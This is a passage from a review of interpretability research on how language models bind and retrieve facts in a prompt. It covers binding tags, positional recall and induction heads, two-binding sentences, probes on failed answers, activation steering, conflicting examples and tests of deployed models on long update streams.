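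The models handled removal by tagging the object, which made it less likely as an answer for any box. This usually works when each object exists only once, but it can fail when the prompt removes an object from a box that doesn't contain it. If the hat is in Box 3 and the prompt says to remove the hat from Box 0, Box 3 should still contain the hat. CodeLlama-13B wrongly left out the object in 84% of such cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. Erasing the tag in one layer restored the object in 66% of CodeLlama-13B's failures and 59% of Llama-3.1-70B's. When the prompt removed an object and later put it into another box, CodeLlama-13B left it out 62% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B only 1%.

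Other results show effects spreading to neighbouring boxes. Removing an object from a box other than the queried one suppressed that object more if the two boxes were close together. The effect was weaker when the queried box was in the middle of the list. It largely disappeared in CodeLlama-13B when the prompt included two solved examples, but persisted in Gemma-2-9B. When Tang and colleagues erased the information in CodeLlama-13B that an object was in its new box, the model often made errors about the other contents too. About 80% of these errors named an object one place away from the right one.

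The third result was observed without an intervention. After a removal, some of CodeLlama-13B's wrong answers listed the remaining contents of the queried box together with objects from adjacent boxes. The model can therefore confuse neighbouring boxes in ordinary use, but Tang and colleagues do not report how often it made this error.

### Recall by position and induction heads

Recall might also vary across a prompt because the beginning and end of a document often contain its most important statements. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, removed this possibility by using random tokens. They tested four transformers and three mainly recurrent models, which compress earlier text into a running state.

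In one experiment, the prompt repeated a token several times, each time followed by a different random token, and ended with the repeated token. All seven models gave a higher probability to the tokens that had followed it earlier, as an induction head would. The size of the increase depended on where those tokens were in the prompt, in a way that differed between models. Mistral-7B favoured tokens that followed later occurrences, while Falcon-Mamba favoured those that followed earlier ones. Gemma-2-9B favoured tokens in the middle when there were few repetitions and tokens near the end when there were many.

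A second experiment is closer to recalling one pair among several. Five short sequences shared a middle token, as in B-A-H and X-A-M, with 200 random tokens between consecutive sequences. The prompt ended with "X A", so the right continuation was "M". The transformers usually gave "M" a higher probability than the other four endings, but those endings also became somewhat more likely because each had followed "A". According to the paper's abstract, recall was weakest for sequences in the middle. The detailed results mostly show an advantage for sequences near the end, so they support an effect of position more clearly than a dip in the middle.

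Bajaj and colleagues then switched off up to 100 induction heads in each transformer. In 13 of 16 comparisons in the first experiment, this reduced recall more than switching off the same number of random heads. In the second experiment, it often spread the probability more evenly over the five endings, so these heads help to separate the right sequence from the others. Switching off 50 or 100 random heads also disrupted the results sometimes.

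The recurrent models also favoured some positions over others, which suggests that attention is not the only source of such preferences. The best evidence comes from Mamba and Falcon-Mamba, because the third model, RecurrentGemma, has some attention layers.

### Newer models rely less on position

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested only models that use rotary position encoding in every layer. Several newer models vary the encoding between layers, and some leave it out of the layers that attend to the whole text. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the interventions on 22 models of both types, again with 20 pairs.

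In all 13 models with the standard design, position explained more answers than either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism. In all nine newer models, one of those two mechanisms explained the most. Position accounted for 46% of answers in Qwen2.5-72B but only 17% in the smallest Gemma 4 model. However, the lexical and reflexive mechanisms together explained more answers than position did in nine of the 13 standard models, so the two groups differ less sharply than the other results suggest.

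These models also differ in size and training data, so Enouen and Galhotra compared three small models that differed only in how they handled attention and position. The first used the standard design. The second restricted half of its layers to the nearest 128 tokens, and the third also removed the position encoding from the other half. Only the third relied clearly less on position than the first. A probe could identify a pair's place in the list from the third model's activations with 83% accuracy, compared with 95% for the standard model, but could identify the linked object equally well in both. Less precise information about order may therefore have led the third model to rely more on the words during training.

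The change improved performance on one task and reduced it on another. When a long text contained several values for one label and the model had to return all of them, the third model scored 81% and the standard one 35%. When the text contained four labels that shared two of their four words and the model had to return one label's value, the third model scored 57% and the standard one 85%. Relying on words could explain the lower score, since it makes similar labels harder to tell apart. But it may not be the only cause, because the second model also scored lower than the standard one on similar labels (75%) without a comparable shift away from position.

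## Sentences that put two bindings on one word

In the lists described so far, each answer belonged to one subject. Bogdan and Lindsey, in *Slot Machines* (2026), tested language models on sentences where one word belongs to two:

"Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks."

The model then has to complete a statement such as "Alice is the one who prepares", where the right answer is "food". "Alice" and "prepares" each appear in both sentences, so neither word alone identifies the answer. The model has to represent which name goes with which verb and which object.

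### Why "food" has two links to carry

*The Semantics of Resource Sharing in Lexical-Functional Grammar* analyses the same construction in the sentence "Bill supported, and Hillary opposed, NAFTA", and treats "NAFTA" as the object of both verbs. That analysis describes what a reader has to understand, but a transformer also has to deal with word order. "Alice" and "prepares" come before "food", so their activations can't contain it. As Ravulapalli and Chadha point out, an earlier word can still serve as an address, but only if a later word's activation refers to it. "Food" therefore needs one link to Alice preparing and another to Bob consuming.

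Adding up the linked words would not work, because the sums for "food" and "drinks" would both contain Alice, prepares, Bob and consumes. A question about what Alice prepares would then match both objects equally well. Equal attention produces the same kind of tie in Huang and colleagues' one-layer model.

Bogdan and Lindsey suggest three ways to avoid this. A model could store each combination of name and verb, such as "Alice prepares", as its own vector. It could keep the two clauses in separate slots (sets of directions in the activation). Or it could put one link on "food" and the other on a neighbouring token, such as the full stop.

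This table illustrates the first two with invented scores. A stored word or combination that matches "Alice prepares" counts as one point.

| What each object stores | Score of "food" | Score of "drinks" |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of the four words | 2 | 2 |
| Two slots, with points added across slots | 2 | 2 |
| Two slots, with each slot's points squared before adding | 4 | 2 |
| One vector for each name-verb combination | 1 | 0 |

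Slots alone do not break the tie. "Food" has both matching words in one slot, while "drinks" has one in each, so the model also needs a step that gives a higher score when both words share a slot. Huang and colleagues' feed-forward memory does this by squaring.

A model could also answer with a single link on "food". It would mark "food" only as the object of the first sentence, find the sentence in which Alice prepares something, and then fetch that sentence's object. This takes two lookups, like the lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues traced. So "food" must carry both links only if the model finds the answer in one step and does not use neighbouring tokens.

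### Two characters at one token

Bogdan and Lindsey had already found that a token in an ordinary description can hold information about two characters. Their prompts described eight characters in turn, each in a passage that implied a trait. Each passage had four full stops, and they trained probes to read the characters' traits from the activations at these full stops.

A standard probe gives one answer for each activation, so it cannot decode two characters' traits at once. Bogdan and Lindsey used several linear classifiers side by side and called each one a slot. Each classifier kept the same weights throughout the text, and the method learned which one to use for each combination of token and character.

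| Model | 1 slot | 2 slots | 3 slots | 4 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.7% | 47.0% | 54.2% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.7% | 44.1% | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 29.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | 51.0% |

The second slot gave the largest gain in all three models. One slot read the trait of the character being described (the current entity), and another read the trait of the character described just before (the previous entity). The third slot helped with more distant characters, especially the first character, whose trait remained readable throughout.

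The percentages look low because they are averages over all the characters. If they cover everyone described up to each token, there are 36 combinations of passage and character, and only 15 involve the current or previous character. Reading those 15 correctly and all the others incorrectly would give 42%.

The two representations are nearly orthogonal (close to right angles), so in "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", the activation at "cool" can contain both "the current character is cool" and "the previous character is tall" without mixing up whose trait is whose. Bogdan and Lindsey saw the same pattern when they trained a separate probe for every combination of token and character, so it did not come from sharing weights between positions. It also appeared when a user and an assistant took turns describing characters, although the roles of the additional slots changed.

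### Questions about neighbours

Bogdan and Lindsey intervened on Qwen3-32B to test whether the model uses these representations. They used lists of six characters, including "Alice is tall. Bob is cool. Carol is funny. David is brave."

The researchers first asked the model who came after Alice in a list, where the right answer was Bob. In a second version of the list, Alice and Carol swapped places, along with their traits, so the right answer became David. The researchers then copied the activations at the sentences about Bob and David from the second version into the first. Those two sentences have the same wording and position in both versions, and only the characters before them differ. Copying the activations still shifted the model's answer towards David.

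Copying only the attention keys produced a larger shift than copying only the values. This makes sense if the model attends to a token marked "the previous character was Alice" and then returns the name there. An induction head works in much the same way, but it matches single tokens instead of whole descriptions.

In another experiment, the researchers asked the model whether any neighbours in a list had opposite traits. The correct answer was "no" for all 200 lists, and they tried to make the model answer "yes". At the word "cool" in Bob's sentence, they subtracted the direction for "the previous character is tall" from the model's activations and added the direction for "the previous character is uncool". They had estimated these directions by averaging activations over 1,000 other lists.

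Copying activations from a list with an uncool Alice would have been less informative, because the activation at "cool" might already encode that the two characters conflict. When a direction for the previous character's trait is added instead, the model still has to compute the conflict.

Making the change at the input to the feed-forward layers made the model more likely to answer "yes", and reversing it made the model less likely to. The same change to the keys and values did not have this effect. This suggests that the feed-forward layers compare the two traits at Bob's token and write the result into the residual stream.

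### Direct questions about a trait

The same information had almost no effect on simpler questions. Bogdan and Lindsey gave the model a list in which Alice was funny and nobody was tall, and asked whether the list included anyone tall. They then copied in activations from a version where Alice was tall. This made the model more likely to answer "yes" when they copied the activations at Alice's own sentence, but it made virtually no difference at Bob's sentence, where the previous-entity representation should now indicate someone tall.

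They also asked for the name of the tall character. In one version Alice was tall and Carol was funny, and in the other their traits were swapped. Copying activations between the two versions changed the answer when done at Alice's and Carol's sentences, but not at the sentences that followed, about Bob and David.

Asking whether anyone is tall is the better test. When the model has to name the tall character, the unchanged activations at Alice's and Carol's sentences still support the original answer and might outweigh a weak signal from Bob's and David's. When nobody in the list is tall, no other tall character competes with the copied information. The researchers measured the scores of "yes" and "no" as well as the final answer, so they could have detected a small influence. For these questions, the model seems to read a character's trait at that character's own tokens, even though a probe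 can also find it one sentence later. *Legible Failures* (2026) looks for a similar gap between the information a probe can read and the information the model uses in lists of eight pairs.

Evidence from a larger model also suggests that language models go back to earlier tokens for this kind of information. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reflect whichever emotion matters at the current token and do not continuously track one character's state. The model can still keep track of a character's emotions by attending to the tokens where they came up.

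### The two-subjects-one-object test

Bogdan and Lindsey had hoped to use the food and drinks sentences to study how a model stores two bindings on one token. But the open models they could have examined often got the sentences wrong, so they compared models by their answers alone.

The test had 400 prompts, made from 100 pairs of sentences with four questions each (what Alice prepares, what Alice consumes, and the same for Bob). The model had to give the object as its next token, without reasoning first. There were two possible objects, so guessing would be right half the time. The researchers left out answers that named neither object, which made up at most 21% of any model's answers.

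They compared the results with two kinds of control sentence:

| Version | Example | Where the model can store each link |
|---|---|---|
| Shared object | Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. | Both on "food" |
| Separated | Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food. | One on each "food" |
| Reversed | Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob. | One on "Alice", one on "Bob" |

With a shared object, Qwen3-32B, the smallest model in the comparison, was barely better than chance. Much larger open models, including Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, also made frequent errors. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently, and did better than the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, respectively.

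Most models were nearly perfect on the separated sentences, so they could handle the names, verbs and question format. They also did much better on the reversed sentences than on those with a shared object. The reversed sentences still mention each object only once, but the object comes first, so the two names that follow can each store one link.

### Why 75% can mean one binding per word

An accuracy of 75% would be well above chance, but a model could reach it without ever storing two bindings on a word. Suppose that each object keeps only the link to the nearest clause. "Food" then stores that Bob consumes it, and "drinks" stores that Alice consumes them. The model answers both questions about consuming correctly and has to guess on the two about preparing:

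(100% + 100% + 50% + 50%) / 4 = 75%

The result is the same if each object stores only the link to the first clause. So only an average clearly above 75% suggests that a model can retrieve both links.

The results for individual questions can be more informative, because storing one fixed clause would make two questions easy and two hard. Bogdan and Lindsey found clear differences between the four questions, and one was consistently harder than the others when the object was shared. These differences show that the models handled some links better than others, but not that they stored exactly one link per word.

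A model that relied on ordinary associations would score 50%. For example, it might link preparing with food and consuming with drinks, which is right for Alice but wrong for Bob.

### A limit on binding or difficult grammar

The controls support Bogdan and Lindsey's explanation that models struggle to store and retrieve two bindings on one token. But both controls also replace an unusual construction with more common ones, so the grammar could be part of the problem.

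Linguists call this construction right node raising. Rimell, Clark and Steedman (2009), in *Unbounded Dependency Recovery for Parser Evaluation*, found it in about 1.2% of the sentences they examined in a standard collection of English text. Their definition also covered simpler phrases, such as "president and chief executive of the company", so sentences with two subjects and two verbs must be rarer. The best of the five parsers they tested recovered 49.4% of the grammatical links in this construction, compared with 82.1% for relative clauses like "the instrument that measures depth". Those parsers worked very differently from language models, so the result is stronger evidence that the construction is hard to analyse than that it causes these errors.

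Difficult grammar causes errors in language models. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) compared plausible sentences with implausible ones that had the same structure. As the sentences became more deeply nested, the six models did increasingly worse on the implausible ones than on the plausible ones, by a median of up to 26.8 percentage points. The models seem to have relied more on what usually goes together when the structure was hard to follow.

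Another useful control would be a sentence such as "Food is what Alice prepares and Bob consumes." It keeps the two active clauses and is still somewhat awkward, but the object comes before both names. If models did well on it, difficult grammar would be a less likely explanation for their failure on the original sentences.

A single word can also give a model access to two facts stated earlier in the prompt. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used prompts that gave an object one colour in reality and another in a painting, then mentioned the object again. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes could read both colours at the later mention, and changing at most four dimensions of the activation there controlled which colour the model gave. However, each colour had its own word earlier in the prompt, and Steele and colleagues conclude that the model rereads the colours from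 those words when it needs them. In the food sentence, both links involve the only word for the object.

Nobody has yet looked inside a model that passes the test. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro are closed, so Bogdan and Lindsey could see only their answers. These models may store both bindings on "food", spread them over neighbouring tokens, or find the right sentence first and then its object. Bogdan and Lindsey note that Feng and Steinhardt found a binding tag that depended partly on the verb, which would help a model store "Alice prepares" as a combination. However, that finding came from sentences with only one link per object.

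What happens inside the models that fail on these sentences is also unexplored, since the interventions on Qwen3-32B used lists. Errors could arise when the model stores the links or when it retrieves them. To help tell which, probes could be trained on the activation at "food" to decode who prepares it and who consumes it. If only one link could be decoded, the problem would likely be storage. If both could, interventions could test which one the model uses.

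The test also required an immediate answer. A model that can write out its reasoning first may restate the sentence as "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food." Each link then has its own word, as in the separated sentences that most models handled almost perfectly.

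## What probes find when the model answers wrongly

In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari used probes to test whether models that answer wrongly fail to link the right answer to its subject, or make the link but don't use it.

Each prompt listed eight subjects with a task for each, in the form "pilot: sing", followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one subject's task. The researchers paired subjects and tasks anew for every prompt, so the models could not answer from information stored in their weights. They trained a probe to predict the correct task from the residual stream at the last position, using one third of the prompts for training, one third to choose the layer and one third for testing. They did this for 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters.

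Two of the models made too few errors to analyse. On the errors of the other 14, the probe identified the right task 32% of the time on average. Random guessing among the eight listed tasks would be right 12.5% of the time, so the probe's accuracy was on average 19.6 percentage points above chance (95% confidence interval 10.1 to 29.6). Accuracy ranged from 8% for Pythia-410M to 65% for OPT-1.3B, with a median of 29%.

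The probe therefore misread most of the failed prompts. If it chose at random among the listed tasks whenever it could not read the right one, it read the answer on only about 22% of the failed prompts (0.22 + 0.78 × 0.125 ≈ 0.32). The probe could read the answer on some prompts but found no sign of it on many others, so both kinds of failure probably occur. The evidence for missing links is weaker, because probes can miss information. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes a study by Nadaf in which, for 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, three different decoders failed to read the answer but vectors taken from the model could still steer its output.

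The share of errors with a readable answer also depends heavily on the set-up. For Pythia-1.4B, it was 64% in this experiment. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) reports 83% and 95% for the same model in two tests with six pairs, and 14% in a third test, where the probe read the last layer and the test prompts were worded differently from the training prompts.

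### Whether the probe reads the pair

A probe could beat the baseline without reading any pairing, for example by favouring the last task in the list. To check this, the researchers kept each list fixed and asked about all eight subjects in turn. A probe that detected only which tasks were present, or which came last, would give the same answer every time and be right once in eight. The actual probes were right about half the time on average and beat the baseline in 15 of the 16 models. These scores include prompts that the models answered correctly, so they don't measure how accurate the probes are specifically when the models answer wrongly.

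A separate implementation with four pairs and no random tokens gave similar results. Across eight models, probes identified the right task for 47% to 80% of errors, compared with 25% for guessing among the listed tasks.

The effect largely disappeared when a later instruction changed a subject's task, or when a task applied only within a stated part of the prompt. In Pythia-1.4B, the probe was right on 31% of errors in the first case and 28% in the second, close to guessing. Making the prompts equally difficult did not remove the difference, and stating in the prompt that later instructions replace earlier ones did not improve the model's answers. This is a serious limit for cases like the blood pressure record, where the right answer is an updated value.

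*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) tested a different task, in which the prompt assigned values to two keys, with filler after each, and asked for one key's value. When Qwen2.5-3B named a wrong value, a probe on the last layer recovered the right one 74% of the time with 256 tokens of filler and 39% of the time with 512. The paper compares these figures with 2%, the accuracy of guessing among about 50 possible values. But a probe that registered only which two values were in the prompt could score 50% by guessing between them, so the 39% figure is weak evidence that a probe could read which value belonged to which key.

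They also copied activations from successful runs into failing ones. Late attention layers tended to restore the right value, and late feed-forward layers tended to work against it.

### Disagreement as a warning of error

If a probe and a model give different answers, at least one of them is wrong. *Legible Failures* scores each of the model's answers by the probe's confidence, with a minus sign if the two disagree. If the probe is 90% confident in "sing" and the model answers "paint", the score is −0.9.

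The researchers used AUROC to measure how well such scores separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. On average, the disagreement score's AUROC was 0.079 higher than that of the model's own confidence, measured as the gap between the scores of its top two tasks. The probe's confidence alone was no better than the model's (a difference of 0.003), which makes sense because the probe can be confident and right when the model is wrong.

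Measuring how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible tasks detected errors almost as well as the disagreement score, without needing a probe. The disagreement score was only 0.025 better, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The probe is therefore more useful for suggesting what the right answer might be than for detecting that something is wrong.

### Steering towards the probe's answer

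The researchers next tested whether the probe's reading could correct the model. For each task word, they averaged the activations from training prompts where that word was the right answer. When the probe and the model disagreed, they changed the activation h at the last position to

h + 0.5 × (length of h) × (direction from the average for the model's answer to the average for the probe's answer)

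The rest of the model then ran as usual. When the probe and the model agreed, nothing changed. This procedure does not require access to the right answer at test time.

The prompts had six pairs and 256 tokens of code-like filler, so the accuracies are not comparable with those from the first experiment. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 16.8 percentage points on average (confidence interval 6.6 to 28.0). The table shows six of these models.

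| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors repaired | Right answers kept | Errors repaired, random direction | Errors repaired, right answer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32% | 75% | 67% | 93% | 8% | 94% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49% | 76% | 63% | 89% | 3% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% | 47% | 29% | 79% | 6% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 42% | 31% | 64% | 5% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25% | 29% | 10% | 86% | 2% | 18% |
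| Qwen2.5-14B | 89% | 90% | 52% | 94% | 18% | 100% |

Steering also turned right answers into wrong ones when the probe misread them. Qwen2.5-1.5B originally got 32 out of 100 prompts right. Steering lost about 12 of those and repaired about 21 errors. It helped overall partly because the model had so many errors to repair. If the model had started at 89% accuracy, the same rates of loss and repair would have made it much worse.

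The last two columns help explain why the models differ. A random vector of the same length repaired few errors, so the vector's direction mattered. Supplying the right answer instead of the probe's reading repaired 94% of errors in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which means the probe's mistakes were the main limit there. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, even the right answer repaired only 18%, so changing the activation at that layer gave little control over the output.

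Steering also did not transfer well to four other models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, where the separate implementation used a fixed layer. It corrected at most 19% of their errors, and supplying the right answer corrected at most 38%.

In a further test on six models, the researchers took the pair that the probe had read and added it to the prompt as text, just before the question. This raised accuracy by 20.5 points on average, while adding a wrong pair in the same format lowered it by 9.6. The probe's pair reduced accuracy only for OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, which was already 94% accurate.

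### Why readable information may go unused

A probe learns to read the activations from labelled examples that the model never received. The model's later layers may read other directions or give more weight to other information. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, call information inert if it is decodable but has no causal effect on the response. They gave models sequences of words generated by moving between neighbouring squares of a hidden grid of words. The activations came to reflect the grid, but the models often failed to use it for a new task. They did much better when the prompt stated each word's position. The traits of previous characters that Bogdan and Lindsey found in Qwen3-32B were similarly inert for direct questions.

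When a probe finds the right answer but the model gives a wrong one, information about the right answer hasn't necessarily been lost between the activation that the probe reads and the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha show this with a counterexample. Suppose that the answer is always Pete or Ann, and that a model always gives "Pete" a score of 0. It gives "Ann" a score of −1 when Ann is right and −2 when Pete is right. The model answers "Pete" every time, and a probe could name Ann on every error. But the score for "Ann" is also enough to determine which answer is right, so no information has been lost and the model only ranks the answers wrongly.

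To test whether Pythia-1.4B discards the correct answer in its final step, researchers trained one decoder on the final activation and another on the scores of the candidate answers. On 193 errors, the activation decoder was right 14% of the time and the score decoder 18%, so they found no sign of such a loss. However, with only 20 training examples per word, the comparison could have missed a difference.

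Steering shows that an activation can influence the answer, but any further conclusion depends on where the steering target came from. When researchers supply the right answer, they may be adding information that the model lacked. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's tests on an early checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B, after 8,000 training steps, supplying the right answer corrected 80% of errors, while using the probe's reading corrected only 19%. By the end of training, the figures were 89% and 64%. The early model already responded to steering in the right direction, but the probe could seldom find that direction.

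When the target comes from the probe, the information must have been in the activation. A successful repair then shows that adding this information back more strongly is enough to correct the answer. The repair doesn't show that the model normally uses the same direction, or that a weak signal along it caused the error.

Steering has been less successful on other kinds of error. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 500 trivia questions and pushed the models' activations along the direction that separated right from wrong answers. This corrected none of the errors at any of six strengths, probably because a single direction for "right" does not specify which answer to give, whereas the binding experiments pushed towards a particular word. The models may also never have learned some of the facts.

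In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a model that overlooked urgent medical cases. A probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated urgent from routine cases with an AUROC of 0.98, but the best steering method for this model corrected only 19 of 79 missed cases and lost 4 of 65 correct detections. The gap between what the model encodes and what it does may be smaller than these figures suggest, because physicians wrote 132 of the 144 urgent cases, while 188 of the 256 routine ones were real patient messages. A probe that only distinguished physician-written cases from real messages would reach an AUROC of about 0.83.

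### One bad example among several

So far the prompts contained one right answer and several distractors, without contradicting themselves. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, studied prompts in which one example breaks the rule that the others follow. For instance:

2 ? 5 = 7, 4 ? 3 = 12, 6 ? 1 = 7, 5 ? 4 = 9, 7 ? 2 =

Three examples show addition and one shows multiplication, so the best answer is 9. A model that follows the multiplication example answers 14. In a second task, the examples translate invented words into colours and objects, and one example gives the wrong colour.

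Jiao and colleagues tested two Qwen3 and two Llama 3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. With four consistent examples, accuracy was between 82% and 99%. Changing one example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58. Accuracy still fell when there were eight examples and the other seven agreed. The size of the drop depended on the position of the changed example. The errors occurred even though the models could reason in writing before answering.

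Of the arithmetic answers that the change made wrong, 81% followed the odd example's rule in Qwen3-4B and 71% did in Llama-3.2-3B. The task used only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so a model that picked a wrong operation at random would follow the odd example half the time. Both rates are well above that, but the high baseline makes them less striking.

Probes detected both rules in the activations, most clearly from the early to middle layers. Jiao and colleagues trained each probe to detect whether any example in the prompt followed its rule, so the result shows that the activations encode the odd example's presence. It does not show that the model used that example's rule to produce a candidate answer.

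To find the layer at which the rules began to affect the output, the researchers took the model's final step, which turns activations into word probabilities, and applied it to the activations of earlier layers. They changed the question to ask for the name of the operation. Both rules had almost no probability until the late layers. At the last layer shown for one model, adding the bad example lowered the right rule's average probability from 0.53 to 0.39 and raised the wrong rule's from 0 to 0.22. The right rule was still more probable on average, so the errors came from prompts where the wrong rule was more probable.

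Jiao and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible for the two stages. Some heads, mostly in early and middle layers, attended strongly to one position in the list and changed their output sharply when the example there was wrong. Others, mostly in late layers, reduced their support for the right rule. Switching off eight heads of the first type improved Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by 11% in relative terms, which would raise 60% to about 67%. Switching off five of the second type improved Qwen3-0.6B by 10%. But switching off heads never improved Qwen3-4B by more than 2%, so these heads explain only a small part of its errors. Switching off random heads made all four models slightly worse.

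### Detecting contradictory statements

In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether activations also reveal contradictions in ordinary text. They collected 5,781 questions with six kinds of conflicting evidence, including false claims, facts that changed over time and opposing opinions. Some questions had one right answer, and others called for a balanced summary. Among the seven models tested, the best accuracy was 68% on facts that changed over time, 62% on false claims and 44% on conflicts that required several steps of reasoning.

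Yang and colleagues paired each conflicting prompt with a consistent version and trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations to tell the two apart. For most kinds of conflict, the probes' AUROC exceeded 0.85 in the middle to late layers. Conflicts about time and about people who share a name became detectable earliest, while false claims and conflicts that required reasoning became detectable in later layers. When news articles differed only in emphasis and framing, the probes performed close to chance.

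The consistent prompts were usually made by deleting the conflicting evidence, so they were also shorter and contained fewer statements. A probe could use these differences without detecting a contradiction. A better control would replace the conflicting statement with an agreeing one of similar length. The poor result for news articles suggests that length alone was not always enough, but these differences could still explain the results for the other kinds.

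All seven models relied most on early evidence when writing their summaries. Yang and colleagues estimated each piece's contribution by measuring how its presence changed the summary's probability under a separate, smaller model. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's summaries about people who share a name, the first piece contributed 69% of the total, although the prompts contained about three pieces on average. After random reordering, the first piece still contributed 59%.

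The activations showed a similar imbalance. Yang and colleagues ran the model on each piece of evidence separately and averaged the resulting activations. When the model received all the pieces together, its activation was closer than this average to the activation for the first piece. They then steered the model towards the average, using one fixed direction for all questions of the same kind. Llama's accuracy rose from 20% to 39% on facts that changed over time and from 25% to 37% on conflicts that required reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy rose by 1 and 10 points, respectively.

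A different steering method, which strengthens the influence of the whole prompt, came within four points of these accuracies in Llama, so much of the improvement may come from relying more on the prompt rather than weighing its parts more evenly. Neither method used the direction that the conflict probes found, so whether the model uses that signal to choose between contradictory statements is still an open question.

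## Tests of deployed models: outdated values and wrong targets

The blood pressure record has three readings for one item, but Wang and Sun tested language models on streams with up to 400 values for each of 46 items. The items were categories such as "visual art" or "landform", and each update gave a category a new word as its value. Updates to different items came in random order. After the stream, the model had to give the latest value of every item. The tests ended in May 2025 and covered commercial models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, along with open models with 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters.

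### More updates, older answers

Each doubling of the number of updates lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. With three updates per item, medium-sized and large models both had 100% accuracy. With 400, the large models were still fairly accurate, but all except one of the medium-sized models had fallen to zero. Among 30 open models, a model's size predicted how well it maintained its accuracy, but the length of text it could accept did not.

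With few updates, the models' wrong answers were mostly values from shortly before the latest one. With more updates, the wrong answers were much older values. With the most updates, models increasingly gave values that had never appeared in the stream, though many wrong answers still came from the first few updates.

These patterns are consistent with different internal causes. Errors close to the latest value suggest an imprecise signal of order, like the one that leads models to confuse neighbouring pairs in the middle of a list. Errors from all over the stream suggest that the signal of order no longer helps the model choose between values. The item's name matches all of its values equally well, so they are nearly tied, and a preference for rare values cannot break the tie because each value normally occurs once. Invented values could come from associations stored in the weights, which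 have more influence when the prompt supplies only a weak signal. But dilution could contribute to all three patterns, and the answers alone are not enough to distinguish it from the other causes.

Adding updates to a stream also makes the prompt longer. To separate the two effects, Wang and Sun kept the stream fixed, with at least 125 updates to each of the 46 items, and varied how many items they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to give two latest values, but right less than 5% of the time when it had to give all 46. The two cases differed in how many answers the model had to find and write in one response. The stream was the same, so neither prompt length nor the number of outdated values per item can explain the drop. A user who asks for one or two current values may therefore get the right ones even when the same model would fail if asked for all of them.

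Accuracy also fell below 40% in every model when each value was ten words long instead of one. Wang and Sun attribute this to the same limited capacity, but a simpler explanation may be that the model had to reproduce the whole string. A model that got each word right 90% of the time would reproduce only 35% of ten-word strings.

Telling the models to disregard all previous updates to an item hardly helped. It changed accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates, and wrong answers then clustered on the values just before the instruction. Inserting a fake exchange, in which a user asked for the current values and an assistant answered, worked much better. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well on 150 updates as it normally did on 30 to 45. Letting models reason before answering did not help in three of four comparisons.

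### First values last longer than latest ones

*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* used the same kind of stream to compare proactive interference with retroactive interference, in which newer values disrupt recall of an older one. It asked 39 models for either the first value of each item or the latest. With three values per item, the models averaged 94% on both questions. With 300, they averaged 25% on first values and 3% on latest ones.

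The researchers summarised each model by the area under its accuracy curve, with the number of values on a logarithmic scale. A model with perfect accuracy throughout would score 188. Every model scored higher on first values than on latest ones, by an average of 69.5 points, which is 1.73 times the standard deviation of the differences (Cohen's d). People in comparable experiments usually show the reverse, with new associations disrupting old ones more than old ones disrupt new ones.

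OpenAI's o1 had the widest gap, scoring 186.4 on first values and 22.0 on latest ones. The model o4-mini also scored exactly 22.0 on latest values. If accuracy changes linearly between the tested levels, a model that is always right with three values and never right with ten or more scores 22.0. Such a sudden collapse may come from a problem in producing the answers rather than from accumulating interference, so these scores need caution. Wang and Sun had to stop testing reasoning models at about 100 updates or fewer because the models ran out of room for their output.

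The researchers also classified 15,162 errors, including some from 15 more models with incomplete results. On questions about the latest value, 56% of errors were other values of the same item and 42.5% contained no value. Only 0.2% were invented values, which conflicts with Wang and Sun's finding that invented values become common. The two studies used different models and scored answers differently, but neither difference clearly explains the conflict.

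According to the paper, more than 97% of wrong retrievals carried no sign of uncertainty. The only such sign in the published breakdown is an explicit refusal, so the 97% also includes missing answers, which a user would notice. By the paper's percentages, about 45% of all errors contained no value, and the other 55% were wrong or incomplete values given without a warning. Errors of the second kind are a serious problem for anyone who relies on a model to read a medical record.

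### Whether attention protects early material

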